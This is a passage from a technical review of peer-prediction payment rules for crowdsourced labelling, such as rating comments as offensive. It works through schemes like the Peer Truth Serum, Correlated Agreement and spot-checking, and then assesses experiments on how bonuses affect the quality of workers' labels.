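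The incentive to answer honestly also holds when most raters shirk. Suppose 90% of raters write "not offensive" without reading. The frequency of "offensive" drops to 1.7%, so a match on it earns about 59 points before subtracting 1. A rater who perceives offence has only a 4.3% chance of a match, but an honest answer still earns 1.53 points on average, the same as when all the other raters are honest. These figures assume a batch large enough to estimate the frequencies well.

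### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh had already used the batch to correct for blind agreement, by subtraction instead of division. They compare a worker with one peer who labelled the same item, and pay

β × (agreement on the shared item − agreement expected from their other labels).

The first term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The second is expected agreement, *fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*), where *f* is the share of the worker's other labels that are "offensive" and *g* is the same share for the peer, computed from different items. This is the rate at which the two would match if each labelled at random in their usual proportions.

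Honest raters in the 10% batch match 80.6% of the time, and the match rate expected by chance is 0.17² + 0.83² = 71.8%. With β = 1, they earn the difference, 0.806 − 0.718 = 0.088 on average. If everyone gives every item the same label, the actual and chance match rates are both 100%, so they earn 0.

The table shows the expected points in the 10% batch. The rules use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

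| Rule | Perceives offence, writes "offensive" | Perceives offence, writes "not offensive" | Average if all are honest | All always write "not offensive" | All always write "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer Truth Serum, fixed base rates | 2.53 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 5.88 |
| Peer Truth Serum, batch version | 1.53 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
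| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.088 | 0 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for workers to put in full effort and report honestly, and that no other equilibrium pays them more. The proof covers tasks with two labels and workers who do better than a coin flip when they try. Each worker must label several items and be unable to tell which peer or items will determine the payment.

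Constant answers are still an equilibrium. If all the others write "not offensive" every time, a rater who reads carefully earns 0 like everyone else, despite the extra effort. But raters no longer have a financial reason to prefer that equilibrium to the honest one. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trusted, competent rater is among those labelling each item.

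The correction gets expensive when one label is very rare. With 1% of comments offensive, the honest average falls to just under 0.01, so the scale β must be about a dollar per comment to cover 1 cent of effort, compared with 11 cents in the 10% batch.

### When neighbouring labels are easy to confuse

With three or more labels, subtracting chance agreement can reward raters for discarding information. Suppose raters label comments "harmless", "rude" or "vile". Each cell below gives the share of comments on which two honest raters choose that pair of labels, with the share expected by chance in brackets.

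| | Peer: harmless | Peer: rude | Peer: vile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater: harmless** | 50% (36%) | 8% (15%) | 2% (9%) |
| **Rater: rude** | 8% (15%) | 10% (6.25%) | 7% (3.75%) |
| **Rater: vile** | 2% (9%) | 7% (3.75%) | 6% (2.25%) |

Honest raters agree on 66% of comments and would agree on 44.5% by chance, so they score the difference, 0.215. If they all write "rude" whenever they think "vile", they agree on 80% against 52% by chance, and score 0.28. Their score rises because, on the same comment, one rater thinks "rude" and the other "vile" more often than chance would predict.

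Shnayder and colleagues designed Correlated Agreement to remove this gain. For each pair of labels *i* and *j*, they calculate

Δ(*i*, *j*) = Pr(rater sees *i*, peer sees *j*) − Pr(rater sees *i*) × Pr(peer sees *j*).

Any pair of labels with a positive Δ counts as a match, even if the labels differ. The rule pays 1 if the two workers' labels on a shared item match, and subtracts 1 if their labels on two different items match. In the example, "rude" and "vile" now match each other, so honest raters score 0.28 and gain nothing by merging them. With two positively correlated labels, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

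No strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and answering without reading earns zero on average. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness. It is weaker than making honesty strictly best. In the example, a rater who finds a comment vile earns just as much for answering "rude", so the requester relies on the rater's goodwill to report "vile". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates the condition for avoiding such ties, which is that no two labels may have the same pattern of positive and negative Δ values.

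Both problems occur with real grading scales. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of students' work in 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The simpler subtraction rule works under a condition that held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none of those with more. Under Correlated Agreement, merging scores never pays more than honesty on any of the questions, and honesty was strictly best on about half, ignoring strategies that merely relabel the scores.

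The requester needs to know only whether Δ is positive for each pair, and can estimate this from the reports themselves. The requester splits the items in half, estimates the signs on one half and uses them to score the other, so that workers can't influence the rule applied to their own answers. This takes more items when there are more labels.

The same Δ must also apply to every item. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) relaxes this requirement by estimating a separate table for each task, and extends the idea to tasks whose answers are related, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine. A separate table for every comment would require many raters per comment, which few labelling budgets allow.

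### Where raters draw the line

When raters are paid simply for agreeing, those with finely graded impressions drift towards giving everything the same label. Frongillo and colleagues find that the subtraction rule stops this, because constant answers are no longer stable. But the rule doesn't let the requester choose how offensive something must be before raters label it "offensive".

With two labels, the rule favours "offensive" whenever a rater thinks a peer is more likely to write it on this comment than on a random one. In the bell-curve example, if the requester wants "offensive" to mean the worst tenth of comments, a rater whose impression falls just short of that cut-off thinks a peer's impression has a 23% chance of being above it, compared with 10% for a random comment. This rater and others with similar impressions therefore write "offensive", and the cut-off falls. It settles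 only at the average, where raters call half the comments offensive. The batch version of the Peer Truth Serum makes the same comparison when there are two labels, so its cut-off settles there too.

An overcorrection of this size would be bad for a platform enforcing a written policy. Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting finer labels, such as low, medium and high, paying for them with Correlated Agreement, and then converting them to two labels. In their bell-curve model, adjusting the payments gives the requester more stable cut-offs to choose from.

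### Agreeing on something other than the task

All these guarantees compare honest reading with answers that ignore the comment. But raters can also agree by looking at the comment without judging it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that anyone can see an essay's length or grammatical mistakes at a glance. These features may have little to do with the essay's quality.

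Suppose half the comments in the 10% batch are longer than 20 words, and all the raters label those offensive and the rest not offensive. They always match, and would match 50% of the time by chance, so they score 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.088 for honest readers. A rater who reads carefully while everyone else labels by length scores 0, so no rater gains by being the only one to abandon the arrangement.

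Gao and colleagues prove that a payment rule based only on raters' reports cannot rule out cases where every rater is better off if they all report an easy cue instead of their judgement, unless the requester knows the statistics of the signal they want. If the cue follows exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, raters earn the same from reporting either one, because the payments depend only on the reports, and using the cue saves them effort.

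Shnayder and colleagues reply that honest reading still pays most if it produces more correlated variation than any cue does. Under Correlated Agreement, the positive Δ values must add up to more for the intended judgement than for the alternative. This is hard to achieve in subjective tasks, where raters' judgements are noisy and a cue may be plain to everyone. In the 10% batch, labelling by any cue that all raters notice, and that appears in between about 5% and 95% of comments, would pay more than honest reading.

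A better defence is that raters would have to settle on the same cue, and strangers have no obvious way to choose one from a comment's many surface features. Radanovic and colleagues warn that workers can exploit any feature that distinguishes the tasks, so requesters should use batches of items that look very similar. They think most crowdsourcing tasks meet this condition. Ten photographs of the same street might, but comments in a batch vary in length, topic and vocabulary.

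Some cues also need no coordination, because they are the natural shortcut. Suppose 60% of the offensive comments and 10% of the others contain a swear word. If all the other raters are honest, someone who only scans for swear words scores 0.063 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.088 for reading properly. With β at 11 cents, enough to make reading worthwhile compared with guessing, the scanner earns about 0.7 cents per comment for almost no work, while the reader's 1 cent only just covers the effort. The requester would have to raise β to about 40 cents to make careful reading the better choice. A shortcut like this would also produce plausible labels, so a requester might not notice it. (A language model that many raters consult could serve as a shared cue in the same way.)

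### Checking a few items instead

Gao and colleagues conclude that requesters should verify a random sample of the work and stop comparing workers with each other. For each label, there is a probability *p* that a trusted evaluator also judges the item and the worker's pay depends on agreeing with that evaluator. Otherwise the worker gets a fixed amount. The smallest sufficient *p* is

cost of effort / (expected reward for honest work when checked − expected reward for the best shortcut when checked).

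For example, suppose the requester pays a dollar times the difference between a rater's agreement with an expert and the chance agreement estimated from other comments. If the expert always knows which comments are really offensive, honest raters in the 10% batch average 12.6 cents per checked comment, while raters who go by length average 0. If raters value the effort of reading a comment at 1 cent, the requester has to check about 8% of the labels to deter them from going by length. Scanning for swear words earns 9 cents per check, so deterring it requires checking about 28%.

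Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer comparison on the unchecked comments can't reduce the number of checks needed. This holds for any of the general-purpose peer rules they examined, as long as raters have a suitable cue. If the requester applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, also on a one-dollar scale, to every unchecked comment, raters who all go by length earn 50 cents on each of those comments, compared with 8.8 cents for honest raters. The requester would have to check about 78% of the labels before honest reading paid everyone more than going by length. Smaller peer payments would narrow the gap, but the number of checks never falls below what checking alone requires.

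Checking alone also gives a stronger guarantee, because honest work is then each rater's best choice whatever the others do. Lehmann agrees that peer comparison should not be used where verification is possible, and notes that even a small chance of verification preserves the incentive to be truthful.

Dasgupta and Ghosh reached the opposite view, that a requester can't afford to verify enough items to motivate effort. They disagree partly because Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the requester nothing, as with grades and points, so a rare check can carry a large reward. A requester paying cash has to balance the cost of experts against the cost of large bonuses. The disagreement also depends on whether workers have shared signals that take little effort to obtain. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model doesn't include any, and their result that a tiny chance of a trusted rater is enough depends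 on that absence.

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, reply that minimising the number of checks in a specific model differs from finding rules that work well in realistic conditions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, show that researchers had used at least three different measures to compare checking with peer comparison, and that these sometimes gave contradictory results. They prove that two of the measures are the same in certain settings, and propose measuring a peer rule's strength by the share of items a requester would have to check to do as well. The requester can then choose between the two methods by working out whether that many checks would cost more than the peer payments.

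The answer also depends on the type of task. A trusted evaluator can check labels that apply a written policy or report a shared perception, but no expert can say whether a rater was really offended, so own-opinion tasks have no such evaluator. On such tasks, checking would penalise honest dissent just as gold questions do, and peer rules that reward minority answers remain more suitable in principle.

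### How fairly the payments track good work

An honest rater may earn more on average than one who doesn't read the comments, but still earn less in a particular batch. Under the Peer Truth Serum, most of the reward for reading comes from a few matches on "offensive". In a batch of 20 comments like those in the 10% example, an honest rater can expect 1.5 such matches on average and has a 22% chance of getting none. A rater who marks all 20 "not offensive" without reading them will earn more than the honest rater in about one batch in six. Over several hundred comments, the honest rater is very unlikely to earn less.

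Burrell and Schoenebeck use the term "measurement integrity" for how reliably a payment rule pays more for better work. They simulated classes of 500 students grading each other's assignments to test whether more accurate graders earned more when everyone reported honestly. Each student graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10, with varying effort and some personal bias towards high or low marks.

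Most of the peer-prediction rules did worse than simple baselines. Rewarding closeness to the average grade worked best, and it measured accuracy almost perfectly once there were enough assignments. Plain agreement also beat every more elaborate rule, including the Peer Truth Serum, except two that were supplemented with a statistical model of how students grade. The same five methods performed best on almost 11,000 real peer grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University, although those results were much noisier.

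The simplest methods were the easiest to game. When payment depended on closeness to the average, students could improve their rank by reporting a grade halfway between their own impression and the usual class mark. One of the two rules that use a statistical model gave virtually no advantage to any strategy Burrell and Schoenebeck tried. That rule needs a model that suits the task, and the model has to come from earlier data.

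The experiment measured quality by squared distance from the true grade, which suits tasks with a hidden correct answer. This measure would count a thoughtful minority opinion as an error, so the high score for plain agreement here is not a reason to use it in tasks that ask for workers' own opinions. The experiment also used few grades per student on an 11-point scale, which puts rules that depend on estimating many frequencies at a disadvantage. A large batch with two labels would suit those rules better.

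### When the bonus depends on a threshold

Requesters often turn scores into pay by giving a fixed bonus to everyone above some cut-off. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this can undo the incentive for honesty. The usual guarantees concern average scores, but a worker paid this way cares about the chance of scoring above the cut-off.

Suppose a requester uses the Peer Truth Serum on a single comment in the 10% batch and pays a bonus only for the maximum score, 5.88 points. An honest rater earns the bonus when both raters perceive offence, which happens 7.3% of the time. A rater who writes "offensive" without reading earns it 17% of the time, despite having a lower average score. Correlated Agreement has a similar flaw for low scores. With two comments, honest raters occasionally get the lowest possible score, while raters who repeat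 the same label never do.

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which, whatever the threshold, honesty gives a worker at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Any rule with bounded scores can meet this standard if the requester converts the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize. But one lottery for a whole batch makes pay very noisy. Dividing the items into groups and holding a small lottery for each recovers some of the lost precision.

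They also propose enforced agreement, a rule in which the requester sets in advance how many times each label should appear. If a worker uses one label too often, the requester randomly switches some of those labels before counting matches with a peer. Suppose the target is 17 "offensive" labels in 100 comments. A worker who labeled every comment "not offensive" would have 17 random labels switched, and would match an honest peer on about 72 comments on average. An honest worker who flagged exactly 17 comments would match on about 81.

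Zhang and colleagues prove that, with two labels and self-predicting beliefs, honesty is best for every threshold, whatever target the requester chooses. The proof does not extend to three or more labels. In simulations based on real labels of chemical compounds, with 50 workers and 500 items, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus cost less for a given level of effort than any other combination they tried.

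The rule may suit tasks that ask for raters' own opinions less well. If a rater truthfully labels 40 comments as offensive, the rule would switch 23 of those labels at random for scoring, and the rater would probably earn less than one with typical reactions. Honesty would still be that rater's best strategy, but people with unusual views might stop taking the job.

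## Experiments on labelling tasks with a known answer

Several research teams tested how real people respond to such payments by offering bonuses on tasks where the team knew the answers and the workers did not.

### Telling workers that agreement pays

Shaw, Horton and Chen had Mechanical Turk workers classify the content of a website and scored their answers out of 5. The 2,055 people who completed the task each read one of 14 texts about incentives. Those who read the control text scored 2.08 on average. A text that threatened to deduct money for disagreeing with other workers raised the average by 0.46, and a text describing the Bayesian Truth Serum raised it by 0.47. A promise of extra money for agreeing added 0.34, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

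Of the texts about agreement in this experiment, only the threat of a deduction clearly improved the answers. The apparent effect of the text offering a reward for matching, which is how a plain agreement payment works, could have been chance. The Bayesian Truth Serum doesn't pay for a match, so its text wasn't about agreement. The results therefore support a weaker conclusion than Faltings and colleagues and Radanovic and colleagues draw when they cite the experiment as showing that schemes based on agreement work best.

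Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, take a much more pessimistic view of the same experiment, seeing little variation between the 14 schemes. They point out that four of the texts tied money to performance, with a reward or a penalty based on either correctness or agreement with other workers. Of these four, only the penalty for disagreement differed significantly from the control.

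These results do not show that penalties work better than rewards. The two agreement texts differ by only 0.12 points, and with groups of this size even a difference of 0.34 could have been chance. Shaw and colleagues thought that the successful texts made people consider how others would answer, which led them to judge more objectively. The reward text also does this, and its estimated effect is in the same direction, so their explanation may well be right.

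Shaw and colleagues paid everyone the maximum whatever they answered, so the experiment tested how people react to reading a promise or a threat once. It can't show what they would do after a few hundred labels, when they had seen which answers earned the money.

### How large the bonus has to be

Ho and colleagues suspect that the effects were weak because the bonus was only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent base payment. To test how much the size of the bonus matters, they paid Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers could also earn a bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. This bonus resembles an agreement payment because other people's answers set the standard.

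A bonus of 5 cents, which was 10% of base pay as in the website experiment, made no visible difference. With a $1 bonus, workers found 1.3 more typos on average than with no bonus (p = 0.042). Across the amounts tested, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found, and most of the gain came below the largest bonus. Very small bonuses may even worsen performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ questions when offered a tiny payment for correct answers than when offered none.

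Ho and colleagues also gave some workers the extra dollar unconditionally, and these workers, too, found 1.3 more typos than the control group. Making the bonus conditional therefore didn't improve the proofreading further, but it saved money because only about half the workers met the target. Total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar.

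Unconditional pay made workers try harder, which it shouldn't do if they are purely selfish. Ho and colleagues think this happened because Mechanical Turk workers worry that the requester will reject poor work. To test this, they promised some workers their base payment if they found just one typo, which anyone could do by reading the first three lines. In the group without a bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5. Flat pay on Mechanical Turk is therefore already a mild form of performance pay, and a bonus has to improve on that.

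The wording of the target also mattered. The article contained only 20 typos, so asking workers to find five was practically the same as asking for 25% of those that others had found. Yet workers with the relative target found 1.9 more typos. They may have guessed that others would find many and aimed high to be safe. An agreement bonus creates similar uncertainty, which could make workers more careful as long as they believe others are being careful too. Asking for every typo that others had found produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

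### Tasks on which effort helps

A bonus can improve answers only on tasks where more effort leads to better work, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. They compared four tasks to see whether this explained where bonuses worked. In each, they used the time workers spent under flat pay as a rough measure of effort, and separately tested a $1 bonus for good work. The proofreading bonus depended on other workers' answers, while the other three used an answer key.

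| Task | Quality of work and time spent under flat pay | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted typos | 0.42 more typos per extra minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Saying whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers than under any other payment tested |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant relationship | No significant improvement |
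| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No significant relationship | No significant improvement at any of three targets |

Workers transcribing handwriting already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Workers on the speech task had more room, since the control group got only 75.4% right, but Ho and colleagues suggest that they had reached the limit of their ability. Someone who can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent may not do any better after hearing it five times.

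The image task also gave better evidence that making a bonus conditional can matter. Workers who could earn a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right did better than those who received a dollar unconditionally, whether or not they knew about the money before accepting the job.

This evidence covers only four tasks, and conscientious workers may be both slower and more accurate, which could partly explain the link between time and quality. Still, a similar pattern appears outside crowdsourcing. Ho and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers on incentives in laboratory experiments, which found that performance pay helped when more effort led to better performance.

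Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice with a simple model. Doing careful work instead of careless work is worthwhile if

bonus × (rise in the chance of earning it) + base pay × (rise in the chance of acceptance) > cost of the extra effort.

The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If a worker thinks careful proofreading raises the chance of reaching the target by 20 percentage points, a $1 bonus adds 20 cents to the expected reward for care, while a 5-cent bonus adds 1 cent.

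For an agreement bonus to work, better answers must also match other people's answers more often. In the batch where 20% of comments are offensive, reading the comments instead of marking everything "not offensive" raises a rater's accuracy from 80% to 88%, but raises the chance of matching an honest peer only from 76% to 79%. An agreement bonus can therefore give workers little reason to make an effort even when effort makes their labels more accurate.

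### Matching an expert or matching a peer

Some of the largest effects come from an experiment that paid workers for matching an expert. Harris (2011) had Mechanical Turk workers judge how well 48 résumés fitted three management jobs, at 6 cents per judgement. A hiring director with 14 years of experience had rated the same résumés and considered 17 of them suitable.

In a yes-or-no version with flat pay, workers picked out 33% of the suitable résumés. Of the résumés they picked, 47% were suitable, only slightly better than the roughly 35% expected from picking at random. When workers could earn 3 cents more for each match with the expert, they picked out 67% of the suitable résumés, and 82% of their picks were suitable. They also spent longer on each résumé.

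Harris told other workers that each mismatch would halve their pay for that judgement, though nobody actually lost money. This also improved the results, but by less. On a five-point scale, workers gave more ratings close to the middle, which Harris saw as a sign of caution. Choosing a middle rating helps a worker avoid being far from the expert, but it hides strong opinions from a requester who wants to know what each rater thought.

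Part of the improvement may have come from the extra money. Workers with a bonus could earn up to twice as much in the five-point version, and no group received the higher amount regardless of its answers. Harris also posted each version as a separate job, so different kinds of workers may have taken them. More importantly for agreement bonuses, the workers were trying to match someone they had reason to think was competent. If they had been paid to match one another, when their judgements were only slightly better than chance, they would have had much less reason to study a résumé.

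In an experiment by Huang and Fu (2013), as Faltings and colleagues describe it, workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. Some earned a bonus if their count matched that of one randomly chosen worker, and others earned one if it matched the correct answer. The bonus for matching another worker improved accuracy more.

This is the most favourable result for plain agreement on a task with a known answer. It is surprising because trying to count correctly is a worker's best strategy under either rule, and a peer makes mistakes that an answer key doesn't. One possible explanation is that many English words can be either nouns or verbs, so a careful worker may be more confident of matching other careful workers than of matching the requester's key. Huang and Fu also got better work simply by telling people that their answers would later be the standard for evaluating others. Some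 of the benefit of peer comparison may therefore come from workers feeling that their answers matter, rather than from the money.

Faltings and colleagues note that the possible answers were about equally likely in both the noun and the website tasks. Neither experiment therefore tested bonuses for plain agreement in the situation where, in theory, these bonuses fail, which is when workers can guess the answer most others will give.

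### Counting devices after a misleading hint

To create that situation, Faltings and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. There were 34. Some workers first read that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image. Others read that the average was 34, and the rest got no hint. A lazy worker, or one guessing what others would say, could answer 60 without counting.

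All the bonus versions had a base payment of 1 cent. Under plain agreement, workers earned 4 cents more if their count was within one of another worker's. Under a simplified Peer Truth Serum, workers earned 1 cent for a match close to the average given in the hint and 6 cents for any other match. A "vague" version promised 4 cents for a reasonable count without defining "reasonable". The table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

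| Payment | No hint | Wrong hint (60) | Correct hint (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Vague bonus | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Plain agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum text | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the wrong hint, plain agreement appeared to do better than flat pay of 5 cents, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Flat pay of 1 cent did better than both. Faltings and colleagues added the 1-cent group to check whether workers had chosen between jobs according to the advertised payment. It is arguably the fairest comparison, because those workers saw the same base pay as the workers who were offered a bonus. Plain agreement had a larger error than 1-cent flat pay without a hint and with the wrong hint, and a smaller error only with the correct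 hint. Faltings and colleagues don't think that such selection explains their results, but most of the evidence that plain agreement helped disappears when it is compared with 1-cent flat pay.

There is also little sign that plain agreement increased the hint's influence. The wrong hint increased the error by about 3.0 devices under plain agreement, compared with 2.7 for a flat cent and 4.6 for a flat 5 cents. In theory, workers who expect others to answer 60 will move towards 60 to earn the bonus. Perhaps these workers expected others to count, or perhaps a few cents weren't worth the effort of predicting others' answers.

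The Peer Truth Serum did much better with the wrong hint. Its error of 0.80 was 86% below that of the 5-cent group (p = 0.009) and 72% below that of the 1-cent group. But these workers had also read that a match near the average paid 1 cent and any other match paid 6. They may have taken this as a warning that the average was a poor guide, and counted more carefully even without thinking about the incentive. Separating the two explanations would require another group that gets the warning without the bonus.

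The advantage over plain agreement is less certain. Faltings and colleagues report p = 0.06 for the comparison with the wrong hint, but their tests appear to be one-sided, counting only differences in the expected direction. With the correct hint, for example, they report p = 0.455 for a gap of only 0.25 devices between the two rules, where a two-sided test would normally give a value close to 0.9. If the tests are one-sided, the equivalent two-sided p-value for the wrong hint is about 0.12.

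Faltings and colleagues offered one version at a time so that workers wouldn't notice the others. They ran one batch of 50 tasks in the morning and another in the evening, only on weekdays, and discarded answers from anyone who had already worked on the photograph. But the groups still worked on different days, which adds to the uncertainty because a difference between the workers available on those days could look like an effect of the payment.

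Group averages are also sensitive to a few extreme answers. In a group of 100, one person typing 340 instead of 34 would shift the average by about 3 devices, which is more than the gap between plain agreement and the Peer Truth Serum. The error of 9.10 for workers who were offered a vague bonus and shown the correct answer is hard to explain without noise of this kind. Averages can also hide poor work, since if half the workers in a group answer 24 and half answer 44, the group's error is zero.

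Faltings and colleagues could set these payments because they had created the bias themselves. A requester would usually need the batch version of the rule.

The Bayesian Truth Serum text, which Faltings and colleagues took from the website experiment, had produced the largest improvement there. On the counting task, it produced the largest error in two of the three columns and the second largest in the other. Workers found it confusing. The share who called the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. Predicting others' answers may have been harder on this task because workers had to give a number rather than choose from a few website categories. A text that helps on one labelling task may not help on another.

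### Students grading each other's code

Radanovic and colleagues tested the batch version of the Peer Truth Serum in an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL. After each of three quizzes, students graded other students' answers with the correct solutions in front of them. In one part of the quiz, students had added missing code, and graders chose which of three or four descriptions fitted the answer. In the other part, students had looked for mistakes in a program, and graders recorded whether the student had found and corrected each one. The researchers then compared these grades with the teaching assistants'.

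The graders earned bonus points towards their own course grade. One group received the maximum bonus for taking part, another earned points for plain agreement, and the third earned points under the Peer Truth Serum. The groups swapped rules from quiz to quiz. Before grading, each student worked through a tutorial on the bonus rule, with an example and a test question.

On the third quiz, these were the error rates:

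| Payment rule | Students | Incorrect grades |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | 14 | 12.0% |
| Plain agreement | 16 | 10.5% |
| Peer Truth Serum, batch version | 16 | 6.9% |

Each student made roughly 25 to 30 judgements. Compared with the constant reward, plain agreement therefore prevented less than half an error per student, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the Peer Truth Serum prevented between one and two (p = 0.0497). Compared with plain agreement, the Peer Truth Serum prevented about one error per student (p = 0.026).

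These p-values are weak evidence. Correcting for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017, and neither result meets that standard. The positive result also comes from only one of three quizzes. After the first two showed no significant differences between the rules, Radanovic and colleagues increased the number of answers each student graded from 4 to 10. This change was reasonable, because more judgements make real differences easier to detect.

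Swapping the rules between groups would have helped separate the effect of a rule from the ability of the students using it if the result had appeared on all three quizzes. But it appeared only on the third, where just one small group of volunteers used each rule. Two or three unusually careful graders in the Peer Truth Serum group could account for much of its lead.

The setting may also have left little room for a bonus to improve accuracy. Students who had the solutions and received a constant reward already got 88% of the grades right. Some of the remaining errors probably came from misunderstanding the code, and, as with the speech recordings, extra effort may not have fixed them.

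Plain agreement bonuses had a small advantage over constant pay in both the grading experiment and the counting experiment with a wrong hint, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the counting experiment, the advantage disappeared when the comparison was with the 1-cent group. The noun-counting result is more encouraging, but that task had no obvious answer for workers to guess. The evidence for the Peer Truth Serum is promising in two very different settings, though neither experiment rules out chance or other explanations.

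### What an answer key can and can't show about subjective work

A bonus that makes people count more carefully may also make them read more carefully. A rater who skims a long comment can miss an insult in the last sentence or fail to notice that a compliment is sarcastic. Such mistakes occur in every kind of subjective task, and experiments with known answers are useful evidence about them, though these experiments are most directly relevant to hidden-answer tasks.

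The share of correct labels can be a poor measure when one label is rare. In the batch with 10% offensive comments, a careful rater labels 89% of them correctly, while someone who marks everything "not offensive" without reading gets 90%. A bonus that led careful raters to do the same would therefore raise the share of correct labels. Experimenters can avoid the problem by counting separately how many offensive comments raters find and how many of their flags are right, as Harris did with suitable résumés.

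Ho and colleagues advise requesters to run a small trial with flat pay before offering a bonus, and to check whether workers who spend longer do better work. This is good advice for a requester who can grade the trial answers. Without an answer key, measuring quality by agreement can mislead the requester. In the 10% batch, careful readers match honest peers less often than someone who doesn't read, so effort would appear to make the labels worse.

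For judgements such as the fit of a résumé, the correct answer also depends on who supplies it. Harris's answer key was the opinion of one hiring director, and another director might have chosen a different 17 candidates. Workers who earned the bonus became better at predicting this director's choices, which is what a company would want if the director made the final decision, but they may not have become better at recognising good managers.

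*Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”* raises the same issue for datasets used to build and test algorithms. It describes these datasets as recording people's "right answers" where no obvious answer exists, and compares answers from crowd workers and scholars on how closely related two concepts are. A bonus could move labels closer to one community's answers and further from another's.

Tasks that ask for workers' own opinions create a more basic difficulty, because an answer key can make lost opinions look like corrected mistakes. Suppose 100 people read a comment and 30 find it offensive, but the correct answer in the key is "not offensive". If a bonus leads 15 of those 30 to write "not offensive", measured accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and agreement between pairs of raters rises from about 58% to 74%. Those changes may be improvements for a platform applying a written policy, but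 a sociologist studying who takes offence would lose half the people of interest. An experimenter would need evidence of what those 15 people thought, which an answer key doesn't provide, to tell whether they had read more carefully or hidden their reaction.

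## Experiments on judgements with no answer key

Two lines of research have tested incentives on judgements with no answer key. Economists have paid raters to match one another on questions such as whether an action is socially appropriate. Survey researchers have told people that honest answers earn more, usually basing this claim on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

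### Paying people to agree on what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), wanted to measure social norms, which they define as a population's shared judgements about what people should and shouldn't do. They had 199 people read about someone dividing $10 with a stranger. In one version, this person starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, each starts with $5, and the person can give or take money.

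Participants rated every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then drew one action at random. Anyone whose rating of that action matched the most common rating in the session earned $5 or $10, depending on the location, on top of $7 for turning up.

This is a form of majority matching, and Krupka and Weber chose it to keep people from reporting their personal preferences. Raters who want to match need a common reference point, and the shared norm was supposed to provide one. The scale had no neutral option, since raters might have picked the middle only because it was an easy answer to match on.

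The ratings reflected more than a general dislike of greed. A final split of $8 to $2 requires giving $2 in the first version and taking $3 in the second. Of the raters who saw the first version, 35% called this split very inappropriate, compared with 55% of those who saw the second. The ratings also helped predict how other people played these games for real money, which would be unlikely if raters had converged on arbitrary answers.

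Paid raters still disagreed when they couldn't tell what others would say. When they rated giving the stranger all $10, 43% chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate". The 57% who didn't choose "very appropriate" would have missed the bonus if the experimenters had drawn this action, but they had no way of knowing which answer was the most common.

Requesters can also choose whose view raters try to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had people born inside and outside the United States rate tipping and lateness, where customs differ between countries. Some raters tried to match a random participant from their own university, and others tried to match someone chosen by place of birth. A rater may reasonably give each group a different answer, so the instruction "match other workers" is incomplete unless it specifies which workers.

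### Classifying messages as promises or empty talk

Houser and Xiao (2010), in *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, applied the idea to short texts, a task closer to ordinary labelling. The messages came from an experiment in which one player could write to another, who then decided whether to trust the writer. Economists wanted to know whether promises affect trust more than other messages do, so they needed people to classify which messages were promises.

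In the game that *How to Analyze Communication Data from Laboratory Experiments* (Wegener, 2021) describes, outside evaluators label each message "promise" or "empty talk" and earn money if their label matches the most common one. The bonus suits a task about shared perception because the economists care about how the recipient probably understood the message, and the typical reading of many outsiders is a reasonable guide to that. Some messages remain ambiguous however many people read them, such as Wegener's example "okay", which could be a promise or empty talk depending on the question it answers.

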